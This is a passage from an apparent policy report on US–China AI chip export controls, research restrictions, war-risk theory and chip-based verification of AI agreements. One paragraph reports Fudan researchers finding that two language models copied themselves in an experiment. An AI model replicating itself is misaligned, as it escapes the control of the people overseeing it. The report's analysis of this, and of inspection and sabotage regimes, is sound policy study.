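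The $2.5 billion is a poor measure of how much money helped China. Divided among 1,400 papers, it comes to about $1.8 million each, far more than a typical paper costs. The total evidently includes the full value of every grant that an author acknowledged, although one grant may fund many papers and people. Acknowledgements are also an imprecise record of who paid for what. Six co-authors may acknowledge the US Navy because it supported one of them. The number of papers also does not measure what the Chinese partner learned that it could not have read after publication.

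The committee's case studies come closer to showing harm. In one, Ruopeng Liu, a Chinese doctoral student, worked at Duke University on an Air Force-funded project to hide objects from microwaves. According to the committee, he encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, which Duke approved, and allegedly passed the laboratory unpublished research. Chinese state media later reported mass production of similar materials, probably for the J-20 stealth fighter. American prosecutors never charged Liu, who denies wrongdoing. Another case involves a document that the committee attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to the document, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. This is useful evidence because a Chinese body described the benefit itself, though institutions often exaggerate their own successes.

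The Duke case began in 2006, long before the current lists. It involved alleged theft of unpublished work, which was already illegal. A ban on collaborating with listed laboratories would have helped only if officials had listed the laboratory involved in time.

### Audits and the universities' reply

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their ties to listed institutions and end the problematic ones within two weeks or risk losing money. The 30 included Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Physics World noted that the Pentagon had not explained how it chose the 30, and that the administration was already in conflict with several prominent universities over other issues.

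Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the original list, and she said most of its member universities had since moved away from partnerships with listed institutions. She worried that the Pentagon would hold universities responsible for partnerships that began before the list existed. Her account of members moving away is consistent with the committee's count, because a few hundred papers a year with defence-linked partners could be what remains after a large decline.

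By October the universities had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", an average of fewer than three each. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) describes these as 80 collaborations with Chinese entities of concern. However, *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that, by the Pentagon's account, some of the actions were precautionary and concerned organisations that were not on the list. These cuts are direct evidence that universities go beyond what the law requires when their funding is at risk.

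Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China rejects the argument that stricter rules would harm science. With its report *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), it released more than 700 pages of investigation files from the National Science Foundation, the main American government funder of basic research outside medicine. The files describe scientists who hid Chinese appointments, salaries and recruitment contracts, and are good evidence that universities don't always know what their staff are doing. But hiding a second salary is different from passing on military technology, and better disclosure rules would address hidden salaries more directly than a ban on co-authors.

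### A narrower science agreement

The United States and China still have an agreement on official scientific cooperation. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in 1979, and their successors renewed it roughly every five years. It lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions. On 13 December 2024, American and Chinese officials signed a protocol that revived it for five years from the date it had lapsed.

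The revived agreement covers only basic research between government agencies, in areas such as weather, earthquakes and public health. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and adds terms on researchers' safety and data sharing. Universities and companies do not need the agreement to work together, so it has little practical effect on AI research. However, an American agency cannot use it for a joint AI safety project, even on a subject that both presidents have endorsed.

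### How much collaboration has fallen

American and Chinese scientists have started to avoid each other, but the best studies of this mostly concern changes that began before the chip rules. Between November 2018 and February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. In late 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, of whom nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several of the best-known cases, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, investigated hundreds of scientists over the same years.

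*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used career histories and publications to measure the effect of rising US-China tension. It compared changes among ethnically Chinese students with changes among other students, to exclude trends that affected everyone. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2% to 6% relative to their colleagues'.

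Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied more than 100,000 American life scientists, comparing those who had worked with people in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After the National Institutes of Health began its investigations, the first group became less productive, particularly when citations were taken into account. The pandemic is a less likely explanation because it disrupted work with Europe too, but it can't be ruled out completely, since China closed its borders for longer.

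Chinese research also suffered after the China Initiative began. Aghion and colleagues (2023) compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors with those who had European ones, and found that the quality of the first group's papers fell. The effect was strongest among the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. Supporters of restrictions could fairly count this as a success, although the study covers science in general, not weapons research.

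| Study | Groups compared | Result | Main suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese and other students, 2016–2019 | 16% less likely to start an American doctorate | Political tension, before the pandemic |
| Jia and colleagues | American scientists with partners in China or elsewhere, 2010–2021 | Lower output, especially when weighted by citations | Health institute investigations |
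| Aghion and colleagues | Chinese researchers with American or European co-authors | Lower-quality papers | China Initiative |

The chip rules that BIS issued in October 2022 cannot have caused any of these effects. A clean test of export controls would compare Chinese universities on the Entity List with similar unlisted universities, before and after each listing. It would also have to account for Proclamation 10043, which probably affects many of the same universities.

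There is less evidence about AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers by American and Chinese co-authors had roughly quadrupled since 2010. Growth slowed to 2.1% in 2021, the lowest rate in that period, but that was again before the chip controls. In early 2026 Wired examined NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and found co-authors from both countries on 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. These figures have no comparison group, but collaboration at the top of the field clearly did not collapse in the three years after the first chip rules. AI research needs little exchange of equipment, and scientists in both countries still publish much of their work.

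### Scientists who leave

Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the last months of the China Initiative. Some 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them. People who feel threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the percentages could be too high. The researchers also used the addresses on scientific papers to track moves. After 2018, departures by scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75%, and by 2021 two-thirds of those leaving went to China. Without a comparison group, this rise can't be attributed to the Initiative alone, because China was also offering better laboratories and salaries, and the pandemic gave many people a reason to go home.

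Leading AI researchers seem to have been more likely to stay. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 top Chinese AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, after the China Initiative, the pandemic and three years of chip controls. High pay and ample computing power are plausible reasons. The chip controls may even have encouraged researchers to stay, because those who move to China have fewer chips to work with. But the study follows only established researchers, so it does not count students who never came to the United States.

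Those students matter more to the United States in the long run. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. If the 16% fall reported in *Building a Wall Around Science* applied to AI and lasted, American laboratories would gradually lose a noticeable part of their staff.

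China depends less on scientific exchange with the United States than it used to. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford examined about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had trained and worked only in China, and about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. Keeping Chinese students out of the United States would therefore not have stopped DeepSeek, though it might have denied the company some of its experienced people.

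### Sharing military research with allies

American rules also obstruct research with allies. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data behind them, and the State Department enforces them more strictly than BIS enforces the dual-use rules. Under ITAR, releasing data to a foreign person counts by default as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen. Releasing data to an Australian engineer who was once a Chinese citizen therefore counts as an export to China as well as Australia. ITAR controls also apply to products that contain a controlled component. If an Australian company puts one controlled American part into its drone, it generally needs American permission to sell the drone to anyone else. Some companies avoid American parts for this reason, as chipmakers may do because of the foreign direct product rule.

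These barriers became a serious problem for AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in September 2021. Its best-known project is a nuclear-powered submarine for Australia, but its second "pillar" covers shared work on AI, undersea sensors and other technology. In August 2024 the State Department created an exemption that lets approved organisations in the three countries exchange most ITAR goods and data without individual licences. The Australian government expected the exemption to cover about 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed such licences.

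The exemption excludes a list of sensitive technologies, including some for missiles, stealth and submarines. Both sides of a transfer must belong to an approved group of users, which favours established defence companies over small AI companies and university departments. The exemption also does not cover Japan or South Korea, which have discussed joining projects in the second pillar.

Australia had to tighten its own rules in return. A 2024 law made it an offence to give controlled military or dual-use technology to many foreign nationals inside Australia without a permit, in effect adopting the American idea of a deemed export. The law exempts citizens of 25 friendly countries, but not Chinese citizens. Parliament also added an exception for fundamental research. Australian universities can now share more technology with Americans, but they need permits to share controlled technology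 with some of their own doctoral students.

The three AUKUS countries worked together on military AI before the ITAR exemption existed. In April 2023, in southern England, they tested a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles that used AI to find and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in the air. That December, their defence ministers announced shared algorithms that help maritime patrol aircraft find submarines by processing data from floating sonar sensors. The United States and Japan also agreed that month to study AI for drones that would fly beside fighter jets. ITAR evidently slows such projects more than it prevents them. AUKUS began a year before the major chip controls, so those controls cannot have created it, though both came from the same concern about China.

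### Security against knowledge

The main disagreement about restricting open research is over how much a collaborator gains before publication. Anyone in Beijing can read a published paper, but a collaborator also sees failed experiments, learns techniques that papers leave out and gets the results months earlier. Moolenaar's committee thinks this advantage is large in fields such as hypersonics. That is plausible for work that depends on practical skill and special equipment, so a ban on projects with a military academy gives up little and may protect something valuable. The advantage is smaller in much of AI, where authors often publish their code with their papers.

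The harm also grows as the lists get longer. American science loses almost nothing by cutting ties with the PLA's Rocket Force Engineering University, but Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong are leading research universities with thousands of scientists who do no military work. Americans who stop visiting them know less about what China can do. China has made this worse by restricting foreign access to its largest database of academic papers, which the House Select Committee on China cites as proof that the exchange is unequal. The restriction is also a reason to value direct contact, because an American who cannot look up a Chinese paper may still be able to ask its author.

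The lists conflict most clearly with other American aims in AI safety research. In December 2024, scientists at Fudan reported that two language models had copied themselves in an experiment, one of the dangers that Chinese and Western scientists had warned about in Beijing that March. An American group with Pentagon funding can repeat the published experiment, but it needs a waiver to plan a better one with Fudan under the same grant. The Pentagon's ban also covers the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the March meeting, because BIS added the academy to the Entity List after the meeting.

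Joint safety research was rare even before these bans, so they mostly prevent new projects from starting. American scientists can still fund such work with private money or grants from other agencies, but the SIRA Act would rule out the grants. Congress could exempt work on preventing accidents and testing dangerous models, as BIS did for technical standards after it listed Huawei. The exemption would need careful limits, because a method for finding a model's dangerous abilities can also help someone use them.

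## Whether the controls make war less or more likely

Limits on chips and research hurt both countries. American supporters accept this harm partly because they expect a bigger US lead in AI to keep the peace, while critics think the same lead gives Beijing a reason to fight before it grows. The United States and China have not fought each other since October 2022, but they had not fought for decades before that either, so the absence of war doesn't show which side is right. We can still test each argument by examining its steps, some of which are much weaker than others.

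### Deterring an attack

The main argument that the controls prevent war has four steps:

1. China has less computing power than it would have without the controls.
2. The shortage slows the PLA's development of AI.
3. With weaker AI, the PLA is less likely to win a war, most obviously over Taiwan.
4. Chinese leaders know this and decide not to attack.

The argument is weakest in the step from computing power to military AI. The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power, but their effect on the PLA is unproven, partly because many PLA systems need few chips.

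Supporters can reply that AI will matter far more in future wars. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists weapons that advanced AI might make possible, such as a cyberattack that destroys a country's critical infrastructure or sensors that find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers. But the political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), thinks countermeasures could defeat such weapons even if a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, designed them.

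If such weapons are possible, an American lead would strengthen deterrence, but it would also threaten China's nuclear forces. The argument that the controls keep the peace and the argument that they provoke war both depend on chips strongly affecting who would win. If the controls barely affect the PLA, they should do little to prevent or cause a war, unless Chinese leaders believe the effect is large.

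### Buying time for safety

Another argument is that a lead gives the United States time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to slow down and do safety research, and could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength.

Most estimates, however, put Chinese models only three to nine months behind American ones, so American developers who stopped for a year would probably lose their lead. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that such advantages fade too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. Stricter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they would not require anyone to use the extra time for safety.

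That choice to slow down is the weakest part of the argument. An American company that pauses loses ground to other American companies long before a Chinese one catches up, and chip controls don't change that. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would follow human intentions. Abiri argues that governments and companies use the race with China as a reason to remove safety rules. If so, American politicians who want a lead over China are more likely to use it to go faster.

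Some theoretical work supports wanting a larger gap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues model a technology race and find particular dangers when the competitors are closely matched. A developer just ahead of its rival may lose the race if it stops for a month of tests, while one with a long lead can stop and still be ahead. In the same model, safety research can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

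Nuclear history gives less support to the idea that a lead produces agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, according to a study that Hatz reviews. The same study argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. China agreed to an AI dialogue while it was well behind in computing power, but it has not accepted any limit on its models.

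### The security dilemma

Critics of the controls often describe a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look to another like preparations to attack. Neither can be sure of the other's motives, so both prepare for the worst and end up less safe. In this case, Washington restricts chip exports to keep the chips out of weapons, and Beijing sees an attempt to hold China back. Beijing then builds its own chip industry and restricts mineral exports, which American officials take as proof that they were right to worry.

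Export controls on chips are especially easy to misread because chips have so many uses. A rule intended to slow missile design also slows hospitals and online shops. But withholding a chip is less threatening than building a missile, because it changes the two countries' relative strength without giving the United States a new means of attack.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) apply the security dilemma to supply chains. Each country makes itself safer by depending less on the other, but when both do so, both have less to lose from a war. They recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal, which would signal restraint. This remedy suits a security dilemma because the problem is uncertainty about motives. It would help less if Beijing understood American motives but still disliked where the balance of power was heading.

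### Do the controls speed up the race?

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a country might lose it, start a war over it, or win it with an AI that nobody can control. They doubt that China is racing yet. Chinese leaders do not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though they were trying to reach superintelligence first, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to join if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

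Chip controls could contribute to this if Washington's willingness to give up billions of dollars in sales convinces Beijing that AI will decide which country dominates. Beijing's conduct in 2026 suggests that it has not drawn that conclusion. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly have left most of the licensed H200s in Hong Kong. Beijing held them back mostly to protect domestic chipmakers, as a government would if it expected a long competition.

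*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) similarly describes China as focusing on applying AI in areas such as robotics. It adds that Xi's views on superintelligence are hard to know, and that rapid American progress could change them.

The controls may make China more eager to race, but they also make it harder for China to do so. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power can cut corners on safety, but it can't run as many large experiments. Whether the race speeds up overall depends on which effect is stronger, and so far there is better evidence for the shortage of chips than for the added eagerness.

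### Fighting before the balance shifts

The more serious worry is preventive war, in which a state that expects to become weaker fights while it still has a good chance of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard account. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength to demand more later.

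Suppose the United States and China are competing for influence over Taiwan, worth 1 in each of two periods. China would win a war with probability p<sub>1</sub> now and p<sub>2</sub> later, and the winner takes all the influence from then on. A war costs China the same amount, c, whenever it happens, and c is smaller than p<sub>2</sub>. If China fights now, it can expect on average:

2p<sub>1</sub> − c

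If it waits, the most the United States can offer today is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the United States will offer only enough to prevent a war then, which is p<sub>2</sub> − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + p<sub>2</sub> − c

The cost of war appears in both expressions and cancels out. China does better by fighting now if 2p<sub>1</sub> is greater than 1 + p<sub>2</sub>, or, rearranged, if:

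p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> > 1 − p<sub>1</sub>

The left side measures how far China's chances will fall. When the inequality holds, no concession today can prevent a war, because even getting the whole prize for one period does not make up for China's weaker position afterwards.

The table shows several cases with invented numbers. In the last case, there are no controls, China catches up quickly, and the United States is the side that expects to decline.

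| Case | Declining side | Its chance now | Its chance later | Fighting now | Waiting | Can a deal prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls cause a large, fast fall | China | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 − c | 1.3 − c | No |
| Controls cause a smaller fall | China | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 − c | 1.4 − c | Yes |
| Controls work more slowly | China | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 − c | 1.5 − c | Yes |
| Controls weaken China now as well as later | China | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 − c | 1.3 − c | Yes |
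| No controls, and China catches up fast | United States | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 − c | 1.3 − c | No |

We cannot tell from the theory alone whether the controls make war more likely. They might lower China's chances later, lower them now, or change how quickly those chances fall, and each would affect the risk of war differently. The controls might also stop an American decline that would otherwise have tempted Washington to fight, and requiring licences is a much safer way to slow a rival than an air strike. Such a temptation is plausible, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall.

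Chip controls do resemble the dangerous case in one way. They hurt China more later than now, because China keeps the chips it already has, and those remain useful for several years.

### How far the model fits

Two periods are a simplification, and the reassuring result for a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 depends on it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies a version in which the dispute goes on indefinitely and war destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both states care about the distant future almost as much as the present, the declining one prefers to fight when:

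(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − d) > d

For a fall of 0.2, this holds if war destroys less than a sixth of what is at stake; for a fall of 0.4, the limit is two-sevenths, or about 29%. One generous concession does little to offset an endless series of worse years, so a smaller decline can lead to war. But the losses from war no longer cancel out. A nuclear war over Taiwan would destroy far more than 29% of what either government wants, and even a small risk of one raises the expected losses from a conventional attack.

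The two-period model also implies that a state will not start a preventive war unless its chance of winning today is better than even. In January 2023 CSIS published a wargame in which players fought over a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, without varying either side's access to AI chips. China failed to take the island in most games, although the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. China did much better if the United States stayed out. Chinese planners who expect similar results have little reason to fight early, but their estimate of China's chances could be much higher if they doubt that the United States would intervene.

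The preventive argument's weakest assumption is that China expects to decline. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that China's rapid military build-up has tilted the balance across the Taiwan Strait towards Beijing. Ships, missiles and distance matter at least as much as AI in a war over Taiwan. If China is still gaining overall and the controls only slow it down, waiting remains attractive to Beijing, and the United States is the side with a reason to worry about delay.

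Superintelligence could reverse this if only one country had it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this using Fearon's theory. It puts the probability above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others. That country could then break any earlier promise without punishment, so rivals might fight to prevent this even if they would gladly have shared the benefits. In the model, p<sub>2</sub> would drop close to zero.

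Such a fear would have to be strong to start a war between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, but think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Trump and Xi now discuss superintelligence at summits, so leaders may be less dismissive than they were, but the two presidents have responded with talks.

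Fearon is cautious about explaining wars by preventive motives. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk a general war because they feared Russia's growing strength. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doubts that this fear alone caused the war. It made other causes more dangerous. A relative decline in AI would most plausibly have the same effect, making a crisis over Taiwan that began for political reasons more dangerous.

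He also notes that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength. Selling China advanced chips would do this in principle. Delivered chips are a real transfer of power because Washington cannot take them back, whereas a promise of future licences is worth little after the sudden changes of 2025 and 2026. But the same chips could help the PLA if war came anyway.

### Disagreeing about who would win

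The other main cause of war in Fearon's account is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to bluff or to hide them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia and most European observers thought Russia would easily defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not reveal it without giving away its plans, and Russia refused to compromise.

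AI makes such mistakes easier to make. Analysts can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but they cannot see what software runs inside. The controls add to the uncertainty because they give Chinese buyers a reason to hide some of their chips. Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of smuggled chips is more than five times its low estimate. An American official who believed the low estimate and a Chinese official who knew the high one was correct could disagree about which side was stronger.

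### Taiwan's silicon shield

Taiwan makes nearly all the world's advanced AI chips, and many people think this helps protect it. According to this idea, known as the silicon shield, China will not attack because a war would cut off chips its economy needs, and the United States will defend the island because it needs them too. Critics of the controls argue that China has less to lose from a war now that it is barred from buying the best chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

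This is true, but the controls have removed only part of China's dependence. TSMC can still make phone processors and many other chips for Chinese customers. Smuggled and rented chips also come mostly from TSMC, and a war would stop new supplies of those too.

Chips are also a small part of what China would lose in a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by about 17% in the first year. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Xi had told the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, that Washington was trying to goad China into attacking Taiwan. He reportedly said that he would not take the bait and that a conflict with the United States would destroy many of China's achievements. They spoke in April 2023, six months after the first major chip rules. Xi may have had diplomatic reasons for saying this,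 but his remarks give no sign that losing access to chips had made him think a war would do China little harm.

Pham and Scholten accept that dependence can deter war but think the usual account misses why. Their research suggests that a country's dependence on goods it cannot get elsewhere matters more than how much it trades. They worry that the controls push China to make its own chips and machines, which would remove that restraint. Their argument is weak on how much of this push comes from the controls, because China began its chip programme years earlier. It also assumes that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over time. They acknowledge that someone who thinks the danger is greatest in the next few years might reasonably prefer a technological edge now.

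### Capturing or destroying the factories

An invader might hope to take TSMC's factories and use them, and some Chinese commentators have suggested doing so. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-backed research centre in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. She spoke several months before the first major chip rules, and there is no evidence that the leadership adopted the idea.

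Captured factories would probably not run for long. TSMC's most advanced production lines need ASML's EUV machines, which use German lasers and mirrors. The lines also need Japanese chemicals, American design software, and constant deliveries of spare parts. Pham and Scholten compare these suppliers to Roman soldiers who locked their shields together to protect one another. ASML and TSMC have reportedly prepared a way to disable the machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". Skilled engineers might also leave or refuse to work.

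But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that China could have a reason to attack Taiwan to deny chips to the United States, which would not require keeping the factories working. American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan, while the controls have left China with less to lose if production there stops. The factories TSMC is building in Arizona will reduce American dependence, but probably not by much before 2030. If Beijing believed it was falling permanently behind, it might want to act before then.

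The argument has become weaker as American data centres have installed more chips. If a war ended Nvidia's production, Huawei would need about 26 years at its current rate to match the computing power of the chips that Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. If only half of those chips went to American data centres, Huawei would still need about 13 years to match that half. Huawei would hope to expand production, but a war would also cut off the foreign memory and machine parts that its suppliers need. Destroying TSMC would therefore slow American AI, but China would still take a long time to catch up.

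Powers-Riggs and Bresnick do not predict an attack on these grounds. They consider Taiwan's political status by far the most important factor for Beijing, and say it has reasons to be cautious, including a fragile economy, corruption in the PLA and the PLA's lack of combat experience. Competition over chips might affect when China acts, but is unlikely to be its reason for acting.

The factories in Arizona reduce what China could gain by stopping production in Taiwan. But Pham and Scholten point out that a United States with its own supply may also be less willing to fight for the island. They favour spreading production among allies, with some of it in Arizona, over trying to bring the whole supply chain to America.

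### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Critics who fear that restrictions can provoke war often cite Japan. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and used the freeze to stop oil sales. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from America, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut it off. Japan's reserves would last roughly two years. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and began its campaign to capture South-East Asia, including the Dutch oilfields.

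According to the political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, whether trade makes war more or less likely depends more on leaders' expectations of future trade than on the current level of trade. A country that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on receiving them, but it has a reason to fight for them if it expects to lose them.

Copeland's theory supports part of the case against the chip controls, because Chinese leaders have had good reason since 2022 to expect their access to chips to worsen. But it conflicts with the idea of the silicon shield. Pham and Scholten fear that a self-sufficient China would have less to lose from war, whereas Copeland's theory implies that it would have less reason to start one. Huawei's progress could therefore make war more or less likely, depending on which effect is stronger.

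Chips also differ from oil in ways that make a repeat of 1941 less likely.

| | Oil in 1941 | AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| After a cut-off | Reserves shrink every day | Existing chips keep working but fall behind newer ones |
| Military need | Ships and aircraft cannot move without it | Most existing weapons do not need advanced AI chips |
| Other sources | Very few | Chinese, smuggled, rented and some licensed chips |
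| Supply that an invader could take | Oilfields that it could repair and use | Factories that would probably stop working |

Because of these differences, China has no deadline like the one Japanese admirals faced. Pham and Scholten emphasise the last row because conquest could solve Japan's problem but would not solve China's.

The closer parallel is the fear of decline. Japanese naval planners thought their fleet was about 70% as strong as America's in late 1941 and expected the figure to fall to about 30% by 1944, as new American ships entered service. Japan attacked even though many in Tokyo thought its chances of winning were poor, so states do not always need a better-than-even chance of winning to start a war. But Japan was already fighting a long war in China, which the embargo was meant to stop. Beijing is not in a comparable position, and the American restrictions on chips do not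 affect most of its trade.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose preventing a dangerous AI race through threats of sabotage. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, no country would try to gain total dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

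The threats could escalate gradually:

1. Spies find out what a rival's developers are doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks hit a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defence against this is impractical. No country can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars including chips, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the threats from causing a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each level means, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

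Unlike American policy, this plan uses chip controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments track enriched uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will help. Their plan does not depend on keeping China far behind, and they say that major powers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. By that reasoning, controls designed to give the United States the largest possible lead would make Chinese sabotage more likely.

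Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of the plan, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, based on uncertain evidence about what it is building. If a government waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a system that posed no serious danger. In Fearon's terms, MAIM is meant to prevent a sudden shift in power by threatening a limited preventive attack, so it has many of the dangers of preventive war.

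Supporters can answer that secret sabotage is much less dangerous than an invasion, and that states already spy on and hack one another. Sabotage also does not have to be certain to succeed to work as a deterrent, because a company may hesitate to spend $100 billion on a project that a foreign government has a reasonable chance of ruining.

The present controls complicate such threats. They leave China with fewer large data centres, which makes its main projects easier to disrupt than American ones. But they also encourage Chinese companies to use smuggled chips at unknown sites and rented chips in countries such as Malaysia. American officials would have trouble finding the smuggled chips, and attacking the rented ones would mean striking a third country. The value of a threat to stop a dangerous project, or a promise not to build one, depends on how well each government knows where the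 other's chips are and what they are used for.

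## Chips as a means of verifying AI agreements

A government is unlikely to accept limits on its AI unless it can tell whether its rivals are keeping to theirs. The United States and China have so far agreed only to hold talks and warn each other of incidents, which requires no inspectors. A limit on training dangerous models would require inspections, and chips are the easiest part of AI to inspect. Anyone can copy a finished model in secret, but a large training run needs thousands of chips, which come from a few factories and fill buildings that satellites can see. Some researchers therefore think the concentrated supply that lets Washington deny chips to China could also support an agreement in which countries that accept inspection get access to chips.

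### What an inspector would need to know

If the United States and China agreed to tell each other before training any model above a certain size, an inspector would have to find out how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds the question of who is using them. A chip in Malaysia can be in the building where it is supposed to be while a company on the Entity List rents it through an intermediary. Hoefer's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* opposes location tracking partly for this reason.

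The count could start with a registry in which makers and sellers record every transfer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A registry misses any chip that its owner hides, so inspectors would also have to visit data centres. They would not need to check every chip. If an owner has secretly moved n chips and inspectors check a random fraction p of all the entries, their chance of finding at least one chip missing is:

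1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Checking 1% of the entries gives inspectors a 95% chance of noticing that 300 chips are missing, but only an 18% chance if 20 are missing. Sampling is therefore good at detecting the large diversions needed for a big training run, but poor at detecting the small purchases that are enough for many military laboratories.

Establishing what the chips are doing is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, in data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who disguises the work. A developer could also split a training run into smaller jobs that appear unrelated. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations to train, which could in theory be split into 58 jobs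 of 10<sup>22</sup> each.

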